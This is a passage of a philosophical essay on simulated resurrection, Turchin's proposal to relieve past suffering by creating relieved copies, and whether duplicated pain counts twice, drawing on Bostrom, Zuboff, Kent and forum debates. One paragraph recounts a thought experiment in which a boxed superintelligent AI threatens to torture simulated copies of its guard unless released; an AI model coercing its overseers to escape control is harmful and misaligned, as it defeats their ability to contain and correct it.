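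Another commenter gives a more self-interested reason. The people who will build these minds may need rescuing themselves one day, so they will want "rescue people" to be the right answer. This may well predict what they will decide, but it isn't evidence that they will be right.

Personal bonds explain why a grandchild would choose Edith over a stranger, but they have little to do with what she suffered. Grandchildren love a happy grandmother at least as much as a miserable one. Under a rule that favours the worst off, the person with the best claim may have spent a short life hated or ignored. Turchin's chain of relatives, each asking for their own dead, would eventually reach most such people through their mothers, and would also reach some whose mothers had abandoned them.

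### Whether the dead have a claim that possible people lack

Bonds with the dead are facts about the living, but if the dead have claims of their own, a resurrector's preference for reviving Edith over creating a new person would be more than a matter of taste. The longest argument about this is in the comments under *Resurrection through simulation*, where one commenter wanted to create better minds from scratch and several others wanted to bring back the dead.

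The critic argued that in a large enough universe every possible mind has probably existed somewhere, so having existed once doesn't set a mind apart. An opponent replied that distance matters, because a town deciding whether to pave over a forest consults the people who live nearby and ignores any forest lovers in remote parts of the universe. The critic thought the town ignores them for a simpler reason, which is that they will never find out about the forest.

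The opponent replied that the dead never find out either, yet we still think it wrong to ruin a dead man's reputation. People also do things because a dead friend would have wanted them to. On this account, a wish counts even if the person never learns whether it came true, provided it was about their own life. The critic's last objection was that neither mind exists when the builder decides. The opponent answered that the dead person's mind does exist "if you think four-dimensionally." The dead person exists in our universe's past, much as a person in Australia exists in another place, while a newly invented mind exists nowhere in our history. The two eventually agreed that they had different moral intuitions and ended the discussion.

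The opponent's argument was stronger here. If the AI never creates some happy new person, nobody's life has gone worse as a result, but if it leaves Edith dead, there is a particular woman who wanted to live, had nine terrible years and died at fifty-one. This difference is part of ordinary morality. A son who promises his dying father to publish the father's poems, then burns them after the funeral, has wronged his father even though the father will never know, whereas nobody can break a promise to a person who never exists.

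Such a claim may still be weak. Most people would excuse the son if he had to sell his house to publish the poems, and a resurrection simulation would require a civilisation to give up more than that. The claim is also to what the dead person wanted. Edith hoped for a resurrection without pain, so her wish is a reason to bring her back but also a reason not to do it through the re-run. An AI that cited her claim to justify putting her through the neuralgia would be hurting her in order to enforce her rights.

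The claim also depends on the recovered woman being Edith herself. If she is only a good copy, she was a merely possible person before the AI made her, and had no claim to exist.

The women in the failed drafts had no claim to exist, but once the AI has created them, each has as good a claim as anyone alive not to be tortured. If the AI goes through a hundred failed drafts to find Edith, it will have overridden the claims of a hundred living women to honour the claim of one dead woman.

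## The view that copies could rescue people from their suffering

A second life would begin only after Edith had suffered through all nine years of her illness and died. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin proposes that a future AI, built long after her death, could relieve her during the illness itself. He had once heard screams from a burning house, where a young girl died behind barred windows, and he wanted to know whether anything could be done about past pain. His answer is *rescue by copies*, in which the AI creates many continuations of the suffering person where the pain has stopped, so that she should expect to become one of them. Turchin would use the same method for people a malevolent AI might torture in another universe, and for animals as far back as the dinosaurs.

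### Expecting to be one of many copies

Turchin treats a life as a chain of *observer-moments*, each a brief stretch of one person's experience. For example, the third second of an attack Edith had in 1886 is one observer-moment, and the fourth second is the next.

To explain what she should expect, Turchin imagines 100 copies of a person in 100 boxes. The boxes look the same from inside, but 99 are red on the outside and one is green. Each copy can know everything about the arrangement and still not know which of the 100 they are, which philosophers call *indexical uncertainty*. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, which Turchin takes from Bostrom, each copy should reason as if they were picked at random from all 100. Each should therefore be 99 per cent confident of being in a red box.

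Turchin applies this reasoning to the next moment of a life. If several people will shortly exist who all remember being Edith now, her chance of becoming a relieved one is the relieved share of the total. With *n* relieved successors and one still in pain, that chance is

*n*/(*n* + 1).

With a thousand relieved successors, Edith's probability of relief is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. So an AI that wants her to expect relief only has to make enough of them. On this theory, it could even make them in another century or another universe.

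### Copying the pain, or only the relief

Turchin first posted the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*. In that version, the AI copies the painful moment itself. It creates 1,000 copies of Edith in her third second of pain. None of the 1,001 women can tell whether she is in Edith's workshop or in the AI's simulation, and each concludes that she is probably in the simulation. The AI then lets the copies' pain fade and gives each of them a happy life. The original Edith goes on to her fourth second of pain, and the AI copies that second and treats the new copies in the same way.

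The post admits this would multiply the suffering by about a thousand. Turchin tried to excuse it by discounting very short pains, arguing that a tenth of a second of agony is bearable if it then stops.

In the revised version, the AI creates 1,000 versions of the fourth second without ever copying the third. In each version, a woman remembers the third second but is no longer in pain. Turchin gives the example of a woman dying of cancer at midnight. One second later, 1,000 copies of her hear that they are cured. He now says his peers were right to reject the original version.

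Suppose Edith has ten painful moments. The original version adds 1,000 copies of each, raising the total number of painful moments to 10,010. The revised version leaves the total at ten and adds 10,000 happy lives. This count holds only if the relief is immediate and complete. If each of the 10,000 women spent one moment with a tenth of the pain, together they would add the equivalent of 1,000 full moments of pain. Turchin expects human pain to stop instantly, and would let it fade in steps only where a sudden change might break the chain between one moment and the next. He also notes that the memory of such pain could be traumatic, so the AI would have to treat that too.

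The AI could also begin before the pain starts. Turchin considers copying the last bearable moment, so that the person probably never experiences what follows. He thinks this would help little in a long ordeal, because the earlier moments are also terrible. It might work better for Edith than for most people, because her attacks lasted a minute and she had calm hours between them. Her copies would have no memory of that attack, so the AI would avoid the difficulty of blunting. The usual revised version still has this difficulty, because a woman who wakes in the fourth second must be changed by three seconds of pain that nobody in the simulation felt.

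### What a rescue would cost

Edith was in pain for 550 hours, or about two million seconds. To rescue her, the AI would have to run 1,000 new lives for each of those seconds, about two billion in all.

Turchin suggests several ways to reduce the number of lives. The AI could again ignore pain below a high threshold, here the level at which a person would rationally choose suicide. It could act every two seconds instead of continuously, if people can bear even terrible pain for that long. And it could create a single relieved successor each time. If one in twenty of Edith's attacks was bad enough, these changes would reduce the number of lives to about 49,000, but the AI would not relieve her other attacks.

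Making only one successor each time gives Edith an even chance of relief at every step. Turchin multiplies these chances, so after ten steps she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being in her original life. But counting the women at the end gives a 1 in 11 chance, since ten are relieved and one is in pain. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The I-Less Eye* (2010) connects this kind of discrepancy to false memories. After two presses of a cloning button, someone falsely remembers existing after the first press. The tenth relieved Edith likewise remembers nine steps that took place before the AI made her. Multiplying the chances makes the original much less likely to become her than to become the first relieved Edith, while counting the women makes both equally likely.

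Turchin uses a head count in his boxes example, so it is not obvious that he can justify the smaller probability. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 successors at each step, because even a head count gives Edith only a 1 in 10,001 chance of remaining in pain. But in the version with fewer successors, she might be about a hundred times more likely to remain in pain than he calculates.

### Where the idea came from

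Others had thought of moving people by copying them before Turchin. *The Hour I First Believed* (Scott Alexander, 2018) describes an earlier version, a threat it credits to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk. A superintelligent AI locked in a box tells its guard that it is simulating a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. When the guard says he doesn't care about copies, the AI replies that it made them five minutes ago, that all of them are hearing this message, and that he is therefore probably one of them.

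Alexander calls this "simulation capture" and suggests a stranger interpretation, in which two copies of one mind may be a single stream of experience in two places. On that view, if an AI made a million copies of someone and then altered them, 99.9999 per cent of the person would be inside the simulation. In a post written for April Fools' Day, Alexander imagines an alliance of superintelligences that uses this method to give an afterlife to mortals in universes it cannot reach. It would make a thousand copies of each mortal at the moment of death, so that nobody was left behind. Turchin wants to make the copies in the middle of an illness, which would leave the original person behind.

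The first commenter, RavenclawPrefect, thought this gave consciousness "too much mystical power", because if somebody made a perfect replica of you on the Moon, you would instantly have to become half as conscious on Earth. This is a good objection to the idea that copying makes the original less conscious. Turchin doesn't need that idea, only a claim about what the original should expect, but that claim could be true without any change in the original's pain.

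Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, had already imagined using copies to win a lottery. The player, a conscious computer program with a one-in-a-billion ticket, pauses just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the player, lets them enjoy the news for ten seconds, and merges them back into one. If it loses, the player just wakes up. Since the draw is a quantum event, every ticket wins in some branch of the world. The winning branch has a billionth of the weight but a trillion players in it, so the odds of experiencing a win are about 1,000 to 1 in favor, the same odds that Turchin gives Edith.

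Yudkowsky is reluctant to believe that anybody could win like this, but finds something wrong with each way of denying it. Most of them would also undermine the rescue:

- Extra copies may add no weight to an experience, in which case making more relieved Ediths achieves nothing.
- Copied minds may behave like quantum branches, whose total weight stays the same however often they split. A thousand relieved Ediths would then weigh no more than one.
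- There may be no sense in which anyone can expect to be a particular person in five seconds' time. Edith in her third second of pain would then have no more stake in a relieved successor than in a stranger.

Bostrom replied to Yudkowsky that the player should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen, when the copies have merged. This would be a problem for Turchin, who suggests merging the relieved lives to save computing power. If the AI merged a thousand relieved women into one, Edith's chance of relief might fall from 0.999 to 0.5. Turchin acknowledges that his method resembles the lottery trick and needs what he calls "anthropic magic".

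One of Yudkowsky's commenters, who had sent a question about copying and probability to a mailing list in 1997, asked whether someone facing torture in an hour should spend the hour making copies of themselves who would escape it. The commenter eventually decided that beings who can copy and merge themselves should not use such probabilities to make decisions, and reported twelve years later that no one had made significant progress on the puzzle.

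### What has to be true

The rescue works only if memory alone links one observer-moment to the next. On this view, a later moment is Edith's if it contains the memory of her present one, whatever physical process produced it. Many people find this hard to accept. Wrong Species, another commenter under Alexander's post, cares about a future self "because I will one day become him", but finds it much less compelling to care about a copy whose experiences they will never be able to access. If survival requires continuity in one brain, the relieved copies are different people with false memories, and Edith still suffers the whole attack.

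Turchin takes some comfort from the possibility that his theory of identity is false, because an evil AI could not then capture people by copying them, and death would be a reliable escape. That may reassure people who fear future torture, but it doesn't help those who have already suffered. Edith had neuralgia whichever theory of identity is true, and if Turchin's is false, copies of her could not rescue her from it.

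Turchin also assumes, though he is not certain, that the number of copies determines what Edith should expect. The weight of an experience might instead depend on how much energy the computation uses, on the quantum branch it occurs in, or on whether it happens in a living brain or a computer. If one living brain counted for as much as a thousand simulated ones, a thousand relieved successors in simulation would give her only an even chance of relief. Turchin expects a superintelligent AI to find out what gives an experience weight and supply more of it.

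In some theories of rational choice, the best policy is the one with the best consequences overall, regardless of which copy one is likely to be. Turchin accepts that these theories may lead to a different answer, but thinks that someone in agony who was unsure about the philosophy could still give the rescue a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working, which is better than many cancer treatments. He doesn't derive those figures, and the comparison makes the rescue look better than it is, because even a successful rescue would leave someone suffering, whereas a successful cancer treatment leaves no patient with the cancer.

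The last assumption is that everything possible exists somewhere. The AI doesn't know who was in agony in 1886 or what was in their minds, so it generates minds at random and relies on AIs in other universes to do the same, as with Smith and Simpson. If enough AIs took part, together they could generate every possible person. In a single, finite world, the AI would have to work from her four letters and her DNA, and the rescue would be as uncertain as any other attempt to reconstruct her.

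If everything possible exists, relieved copies of every sufferer exist without any AI's help. Turchin replies that these copies are too rare for anyone to expect to become one. Evil AIs must also exist, and they could make successors in pain as easily as benevolent AIs make relieved ones. Turchin assumes that benevolent AIs have about a million times the resources of evil ones, and argues that if most observers were in hell, we would probably be there too. He admits that an evil AI might still succeed if it spent a whole universe's resources on torturing one randomly chosen person.

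AIs in separate universes cannot talk to one another, so they would have to cooperate by *acausal trade*, in which each predicts what the others would agree to and does its own part. Heinen (2022), in a critique of Alexander's post, argues that such trade is impossible whether or not the AIs simulate one another perfectly. AIs that simply wanted to help might all do the work without a bargain, but none could rely on the others to do the same.

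### The exchange on the Forum

A commenter whom Turchin calls Lukas raised the objection that led Turchin to revise the proposal. In the discussion under *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, Lukas said that a tenth of a second of pain is about ten times less bad than a second of it and should not be discounted further. On that view, a thousand copies that each suffer for a tenth of a second add a hundred seconds of agony. Lukas also pointed out that the AI cannot comfort a copy in pain by making it expect relief, since a mind with a different expectation is no longer a copy.

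Another commenter thought that something had probably gone terribly wrong if the way to prevent suffering was to "simulate individuals suffering intensely in huge quantities". The revision answers this objection if the AI can create a memory of agony without anyone experiencing the agony. Turchin himself warned that AIs might fill the universe with attempts to rescue every ant that ever lived, and suggested limiting the resources they could use.

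The revision does not answer a different objection: "The person who experienced suffering still experienced suffering." Turchin answered that copying is a mere trick only if identity depends on one particular brain. But the objection holds even if identity does not depend on one. If the thousand relieved women really are Edith, the woman who feels the fourth second in the workshop is Edith too, and it hurts her exactly as much as it would have without them.

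The same critic argued that if total or average welfare is what matters, it makes no difference whether the happy people resemble anyone who suffered, so the AI could create happy people from scratch. Turchin replied that the moment of relief would be wonderful, as if an angel had told a cancer patient that the disease was gone. The critic said that the AI could give that joy to anybody by simulating a person who believed she had just been saved. Turchin then argued that if the links between moments don't matter, happy moments of any kind would dilute past suffering. That concedes the critic's point, because it gives the AI no reason to model its happy people on Edith.

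Turchin's better reply is that utilitarianism was not designed to account for how long one person's suffering lasts. Ten seconds of pain spread over ten people may be less terrible than ten seconds for one person who cannot escape it. Lukas was willing to believe that some ethical theory could be built around this, but could not quite see what it would look like. He advised Turchin to make the intuition precise and list it among the assumptions.

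Turchin also claimed that evil AIs would become rarer if they knew that benevolent ones would punish them and take back their victims. The critic doubted that any single strategy could deter AIs with so many possible goals. Deterrence also cannot prevent suffering that no agent causes, such as the pain of trigeminal neuralgia.

Some commenters asked how the plan would help a person in pain. One said that such a person would take no comfort in knowing that people who had once been just like them were now very happy. Another said that sufferers would have to believe someone was going to build the AI, and called this perhaps the most convoluted way of making people optimistic that the commenter had seen.

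### Rescue and resurrection as one procedure

Turchin claims that curing past suffering and raising the dead are technically the same task. An AI would bring Edith back by creating a moment that follows her last one in 1893, and would rescue her from an attack in 1886 by creating a moment that follows a painful one. Since anybody might die at any moment, an AI that provided a good next moment for every possible person at every point in their life would do both at once.

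Turchin sees one difference between rescuing someone from death and from suffering. After Edith's death, no continuation in the workshop competes with the AI's copy, so one successor is enough. During an attack, the woman goes on suffering, so the relieved successors have to outnumber her. Turchin thinks repeated copying removes this difference, because if an AI makes a new successor every second in case Edith dies, the successors will outnumber the original within a few seconds.

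Resurrection and rescue may use the same technology, but they produce different people. Resurrection recovers one Edith, aged fifty-one, who remembers nine years of illness during which nobody came. Rescue produces thousands of Ediths, each of whom remembers being ill until a particular moment and then waking up well. If the AI revived her brother too, he would have thousands of sisters, nearly all of whom had left the life he remembers before he received the letter of 1891, and none of whom would be the woman who wrote it.

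The rescue also doesn't make the resurrection unnecessary. The Edith who stayed in the workshop still dies there in 1893, and she has the best claim of any Edith to a second life, because only she went through everything.

### Whether anyone is rescued

The best argument for calling this a rescue is that ordinary relief doesn't change the past either. A surgeon who cures a patient changes only what comes next, and the pain before the operation still happened. If memory is all that links one moment to another, an AI that gives Edith a painless next moment seems to do the same. But the surgeon's patient is no longer in pain after the operation, whereas the AI still leaves a woman in the workshop in 1886 who remembers the third second of pain and is feeling the fourth.

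Turchin's boxes have the same limitation. Adding 900 more copies in red boxes would lower each copy's chance of being in the green one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but there would still be a copy in the green box.

*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, a 2011 LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky, tests expectations by asking what someone would give up. Its author would not give up a chocolate bar now so that one of the winning copies could have two, and concludes that the copying trick does not make them expect to win. A similar test applies to Edith. Suppose she believed in the rescue and had some laudanum beside her that would start working in half a minute. If she were almost sure to be somewhere else by the next second, she would have little reason to take it. Yet if she didn't, a woman would go through the rest of the attack without it. Her brother would rightly tell her to take the laudanum.

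Edith had never heard of any of this, so the AI would not change what she expected. At most, it would change what she would have been right to expect. If Turchin's assumptions are true, she also gets many extra lives, all of them good, each beginning at one of her worst moments. Anyone who thinks a copy could be Edith after her death should count these lives as benefits to her, but they do not spare her any of the neuralgia.

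Turchin briefly describes how time travel might relieve past suffering directly. If a wormhole into the past existed, it would probably be too narrow for anything larger than a microscopic robot. The robot could multiply, settle secretly in people's brains and turn off their pain when it became unbearable. But the robots would change the history they entered, so Turchin concludes that they would be saving the past of some other, similar world. He also warns that rescue by copies works so closely with agony that a mistake could cause the suffering it was meant to cure. He thinks no one should impose the scheme on an AI until the AI is superintelligent, proven to be benevolent, and able to judge for itself whether the scheme is good.

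## Whether running the same pain again makes things worse

Turchin's rescue would leave Edith's attack in 1886 unchanged and add women elsewhere who feel relief, while a resurrection simulation would add another attack. Most objections to re-runs assume that this makes the world worse, but a commenter under *Resurrection through simulation* disagreed: "Historical suffering already happened and making copies of it doesn't make it worse."

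The commenter thought that the number of exact copies of a person doesn't matter morally as long as there is at least one. The commenter was happy when writing, but did not think a server running a few hundred copies of that happy brain would make the world much better. By the same reasoning, a few hundred copies of a miserable brain would not make it much worse. The commenter thought the important things were which kinds of experience occur and whether the people who have them end up happy. If this is right, an AI could give Edith her thousand good years, and re-running her nine years of neuralgia to get there would not make things worse.

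Another commenter replied that Nick Bostrom disagrees.

### Bostrom's argument for counting both

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains that are identical down to the last atom. Either brain alone would produce a certain experience. He uses *Duplication* for the view that together they produce two experiences that feel exactly alike, and *Unification* for the view that they produce only one. He leaves aside whether there would be one person or two.

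Suppose someone is considering copying a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so nobody could object to it on grounds of suffering. Bostrom considers this implausible. It would mean that torturing a man is less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of his resulting brain state happens to exist elsewhere.

A determined defender of Unification could accept that, but it becomes harder to accept if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely. Chance processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anybody did. On Unification, nobody could cause a pain or a pleasure, because each of them would exist already. The commenter anticipated this and asked why we shouldn't be open to the possibility that nothing we do for others matters. But if Edith's pain already exists elsewhere, so do her thousand good years, and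 an AI that wakes her adds nothing to the world. The commenter can avoid this conclusion if the universe is finite and the pain has happened but the second life has not. Turchin can't avoid it, because his schemes for filling gaps in the records rely on everything possible existing somewhere.

The commenter's fallback was to care about the proportion of futures in which somebody relieves the suffering. The original Edith died without relief, so the proportion is zero. One re-run with a second life raises it to a half, and 99 such re-runs raise it to 99 per cent. An AI could therefore raise the proportion by putting more women through neuralgia, as long as it relieved their suffering afterwards.

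Bostrom's other main argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some unlucky observers will measure 3.1 degrees even if 2.7 is correct. We can still trust our reading because far more observers see the true value than a false one. On Unification, however, each possible experience exists exactly once, so observations of 3.1 would be as common as observations of 2.7, and our reading would be very weak evidence of the true temperature.

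This is a good argument against Unification, but it doesn't refute the commenter, who replied that there may well be two experiences but that it was unclear why anyone should care about the number. That is a claim about value, so no measurement of radiation could disprove it. The case of the copied brain in pain tests it better. If there are two agonies, someone who counts only one has to explain why the other doesn't matter, and the person suffering it would find any explanation hard to accept.

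### Zuboff's swapped brains

Bostrom could find only one explicit opinion on the question in print, and it was on the other side. It came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who reached this view as a boy in 1961. Late that summer, he and a friend discussed whether an infinite universe would contain other boys having the same conversation. In early autumn, the friend mentioned that Soviet scientists had tried to exchange the brains of dogs, and Zuboff thought of a similar experiment on people.

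Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. A scientist feeds both the same signals, so that each seems to be reading the same page. The scientist then swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, too quickly for either to register it. Surely you stay where you are, and the same seems true after each of the other three quarters is swapped. But all the material of each brain is then at the opposite end of the table, just as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and exchanged them, and in that case you would surely have moved. Zuboff doubts that where you are could depend merely on whether the material was moved in quarters or all at once. He concludes that there was only ever one experience and one subject, present in both brains.

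Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter. With ordinary things, how the exchange happens does affect which description we choose. If two village cricket clubs swapped one player a week for eleven weeks, each club would still be in its own village, with a new team. If all the players changed villages on the same afternoon, we would probably say that the teams had moved. Nobody would conclude in either case that there had only ever been one club. Zuboff could answer that a subject, unlike a club, can't be half changed. That would make it harder to say which subject you are, but it wouldn't show that the two brains share a single pain.

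His comparison with a novel is more persuasive. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* in a shop are the same novel, and if one copy burns, the novel still exists. An experience might be like the novel, and the brains like the copies. The experience would then be "a universal across times as well as across brains". The commenter needs this to be true because centuries would separate Edith's brain from the AI's computer.

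But a pain seems more like a performance than a novel. If an orchestra plays a symphony on Friday and again on Saturday, there is only one symphony, but anyone who hates it and has to attend both nights suffers twice. Edith's neuralgia is bad because it hurts while it is happening, and in a re-run it happens again.

Zuboff goes much further than Unification. He argues that every experience has the same immediacy, the quality of being "mine" and "now", and that this is all it takes for an experience to be yours, so all conscious beings are one person. His main evidence is statistical. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm cell out of 200 million arrived first in every generation of your ancestors, whereas on his view you would have been whoever was born. Even if this explains why you exist, it does little to show how many times you are hurt. Zuboff also considers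 a case where one of the two brains feels a jab in the back and the other hears a pleasant voice, and he holds that a single subject has both experiences. So on his theory, if an AI re-ran an attack and the re-run differed from the original, the same person would suffer two different attacks, and the AI's makers would be that person too.

### Whether anyone can count copies

Some people defend the commenter's conclusion by denying that there is any fact about how many copies exist. This is the *Ignore-Copies* view. In principle, somebody could build a computer out of dominoes, or work through the program by hand with a pencil. Suppose a run of falling dominoes produces a conscious pain, and somebody then saws every domino in half so that two thinner rows fall side by side. It is far from obvious that there are now two pains. It is even less obvious that somebody working by hand could double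 the pain by drawing every pencil stroke twice or using a thicker pencil. Defenders of this view argue that if the number of copies isn't well defined, it can't matter morally.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists a puzzle of this kind among the challenges to the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. It credits the puzzle to Bostrom and mentions a later version, the slicing problem, which uses a computer made of water.

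Bostrom thinks that the copies can be counted. He imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious mind. He first imagines a plane running along the middle of every wire, then puts a thin layer of insulation there, and finally moves the two halves far apart. Imagining the plane changes nothing in the computer, and the halves already work separately before they move apart, so the second experience must begin with the insulation. Once insulated, the halves could respond differently to different inputs, which the two sides of a single wire could not do.

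In an earlier draft of the paper, Bostrom suggests that a computer divided by imperfect insulation might produce a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78. He adds that this is no special problem for Duplication, because a single computer made of unreliable parts might produce 0.85 of an experience whether or not Duplication is true.

Fractions of a pain are hard to believe in, but the Ignore-Copies argument fails even without them. Nobody can say exactly how many clouds are in a ragged sky, yet a cloud over Cornwall and another over Kent are certainly two. Edith's brain in 1886 and a computer built centuries after her death are just as clearly separate. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) likewise treats two physically distinct simulations as two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are not one person.

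The borderline cases could still matter to a resurrector. Engineers who need reliable results sometimes run the same program on two processors in step and compare the outputs. If an AI did this with Edith's simulation, it would run two exact copies of her illness. The second processor is useful only if it can produce a different output from the first, and by Bostrom's test that independence creates a second experience. On Duplication, checking for errors this way would double her pain.

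The Ignore-Copies view also conflicts with one explanation of probability in many-worlds quantum physics, in which an observer is briefly unsure which of several identical copies she is.

### Wei Dai's hundred simulations

A puzzle by Wei Dai gives some support to the idea that extra copies matter less. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, humanity learns that it lives in a simulation running as a hundred identical, synchronised copies. The organisation that maintains them is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one running for certain, or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of keeping all hundred and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. On average, one copy survives either way.

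Wei Dai would choose the certain option and expects most people would too. The intuition behind this, which Wei Dai calls "identical copy immortality", is that extra copies add little and losing some matters little as long as one continues. This intuition conflicts with any ethics that gives each individual full weight and adds up the results. Wei Dai offers no solution, but asks in the comments whether the preference comes from partly believing in Unification or from a separate moral view that two identical streams of experience are worth less than twice as much as one.

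The preference for saving one for certain may come from neither. If the hundred simulations each contained a completely different civilisation, many people would probably still save one for certain, because losing everything seems so much worse than losing most of it. The puzzle therefore doesn't isolate what people think about copies.

Suppose that each of a hundred identical simulations contains a woman in agony, and that the operators can either stop 99 of them for certain or take a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of stopping all hundred and a 1 per cent chance of stopping none. On average, one woman goes on suffering either way. If extra copies don't matter, the gamble is far better, because the certain option leaves the agony in existence and so achieves nothing. One of Wei Dai's commenters accepted something close to this, and did not think that torturing fifty copies of a mind was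 any different from torturing one, because the rest are "just redundant information". That view is consistent, but it means that a guard who could free 49 of the fifty by pressing a button would have no reason to press it.

### Kent's repeated lives

*Replication Ethics*, by the physicist Kent (2019), is the most careful treatment of repetition. It imagines that Alice, Bob and some others are 21 years old and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just time to scan them so that they can live out their lives as computer emulations. The computers are sealed off, so the only reason to run the lives is that they are good in themselves. The emulations are deterministic, so a repeated life is the same in every detail.

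Kent compares four options. The operators could run Alice's life *N* times at once on different computers, or *N* times in a row on one computer. They could instead run *N* different people's lives, all at once or one after another.

He finds no good reason to prefer either running the lives at the same time or running them one after another, provided that no catastrophe cuts the series short. This matters because a re-run follows the original life after a very long gap. If two simultaneous copies of a pain count as two, it is hard to see why two copies a thousand years apart should count as one.

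The choice between one person and many is harder. If each life has value *V*, every option is worth *NV*, and the operators should pick Alice every time, since they would only need to scan one brain. Kent describes two intuitions against this. *Replication inferiority* is the view that repeating Alice's life is worth less than running *N* different lives. *Replication futility* is the view that repeating it adds nothing to running it once. Someone could hold the second view because they think the repeats are one experience, as Unification holds, or because they see no value in having more of the same experience, even if the repeats are separate.

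Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He says that if someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, and also promised to run that same year many more times, his gratitude for the reruns would be "at best muted". He suspects that Parfit leaned the same way, because Parfit thought that being divided into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it would double the years to be lived. But Kent says he has no fully satisfactory answers and knows of nobody who claims to have them.

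All the lives in Kent's examples are worth living, and most of the reasons for discounting a repeated good life do not apply to a repeated agony. A universe with a billion Alices seems less interesting than one with a billion different people, but torture is not bad because it is uninteresting. Kent also says it seems unfair to give Alice *N* lives when *N* people could have one each. Fairness makes re-running pain look worse, because Edith would have neuralgia twice while luckier people never had it. Kent points out that Alice cannot tire of her lives as she might tire of oranges, because no copy remembers the others. For the same reason, Edith would not get used to the pain, and her first attack in the re-run would be as much of a shock as it was in 1884.

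The idea that the repeats are one experience could carry over to pain. Kent observes that if only the information processing matters, the number of machines doing it should not affect what the experience is like. That seems right, but the number of machines could still affect how much of the experience there is, just as a second bottle of the same wine adds more wine without changing the taste.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, separate these possibilities according to what makes a life go well. If welfare consists in achieving one's goals, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, and those interests do not grow in proportion to the number of copies. If welfare depends on experience, each copy may have to count separately. Physical pain is about the clearest example of a bad experience, so Edith's neuralgia falls under the second view.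 This is slightly uncertain because part of what is bad about pain is that the person badly wants it to stop, and two identical Ediths would want the same thing. But this would at most discount the frustrated wish, not the pain itself.

### How alike two pains must be

Everything so far concerns exact copies, but a resurrector with only four letters and a DNA sample could not copy Edith's illness exactly. A commenter on *Resurrection through simulation* says that the recreated dead need only be consistent with the surviving evidence, and accepts that a recreated grandfather would differ from the real one more than a recreated father would. A re-run Edith might have an attack on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, or think about her brother during it instead of the rent. Once she remembered such a difference, it would affect her later experiences too, so the two lives would never match exactly again.

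According to *Killing Science Fiction* (2019), conscious states depend on their history, so nobody can copy or repeat them. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) uses the same claim to dismiss Zuboff's duplicate brains. If this is true, the pain in a re-run is always new. But then a computer could not bring Edith back either, and the AI would be hurting someone else.

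If Unification counted only perfectly identical experiences as one, nearly all the pain in a re-run would be extra, but this strict version is hard to defend. Kent imagines two emulations that are identical except that once or twice in a lifetime a single point in the visual field is briefly a slightly different shade. If an exact repeat of a life adds nothing, it would be very odd if this difference made the repeat as valuable as a whole new life. He concludes that nearly identical lives should have nearly the same value as identical ones. For pain, this would mean a very close re-run adds only a little.

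So a defender of re-runs needs a looser standard that counts similar pains as one. But Edith's own 32,850 attacks, each lasting about a minute, were very similar to one another. If they came in 200 noticeably different kinds, and attacks of the same kind counted only once, her nine years of neuralgia would amount to about 200 minutes of pain. Her neighbour's neuralgia would hardly count if it felt like hers. A standard loose enough to excuse the re-run would also make the original illness seem trivial, and then she would hardly need compensation for it.

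The defender could reply that Edith's attack in March 1886 came with different thoughts and memories from the one in April, so the whole experiences differed even if the stabs of pain were alike. But comparing whole experiences brings back the problem of the letters. The AI doesn't know what Edith was thinking in March 1886, so it would have to reproduce thousands of moments that nobody recorded.

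Kent sees a related danger in any formula for the similarity of lives. He asks whether one could define a distance *d*(*L*, *L′*) between two lives, so that lives a short distance apart are together worth little more than one. He warns that people could use such a formula to dehumanise groups they dislike, by arguing that a group of similar people matters less than the same number of varied ones. He suggests that a sensible measure may have to treat the distance between any two people alive today as infinite. If the recreated Edith differed from the original about as much as two sisters with the same illness differ, a measure that counted both sisters' pain in full would also count hers in full.

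A resurrector might still give the looser view some credence. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that repeated pain counts only to the extent that it differs from the original, and that the re-run is nine-tenths the same. Edith's attacks lasted about 550 hours in total, so the AI should expect the re-run to add about 400 hours (0.7 × 550 + 0.3 × 55). Even a fairly generous allowance for the commenter's view would still count most of the pain. A draft that differed greatly from the records would get almost no discount, although it would not bring Edith back.

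### Whether the past still exists

The commenter also argued that, in a "timeless sense", people who suffered in the past "will always be suffering", but that we can give them an end to it that they experience. This argument does not depend on how many experiences identical brains produce. Many philosophers and physicists think that the past is as real as the present. On this view, Edith's attack in 1886 is a permanent part of the world. Zuboff similarly denies that any one moment is the only "now".

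Suppose the past is real, so that an attack in 1886 is a permanent part of the world. If an AI re-runs that attack in the year 3000, the world permanently contains two attacks instead of one. The reality of the past means the first attack always counts toward the total, but it gives no reason to leave out the second.

The commenter also asked why it should matter morally when a program runs. It probably shouldn't, but that means an attack in the year 3000 matters exactly as much as one in 1886. The argument would work only if the two attacks were a single experience, which is the earlier claim about identical copies.

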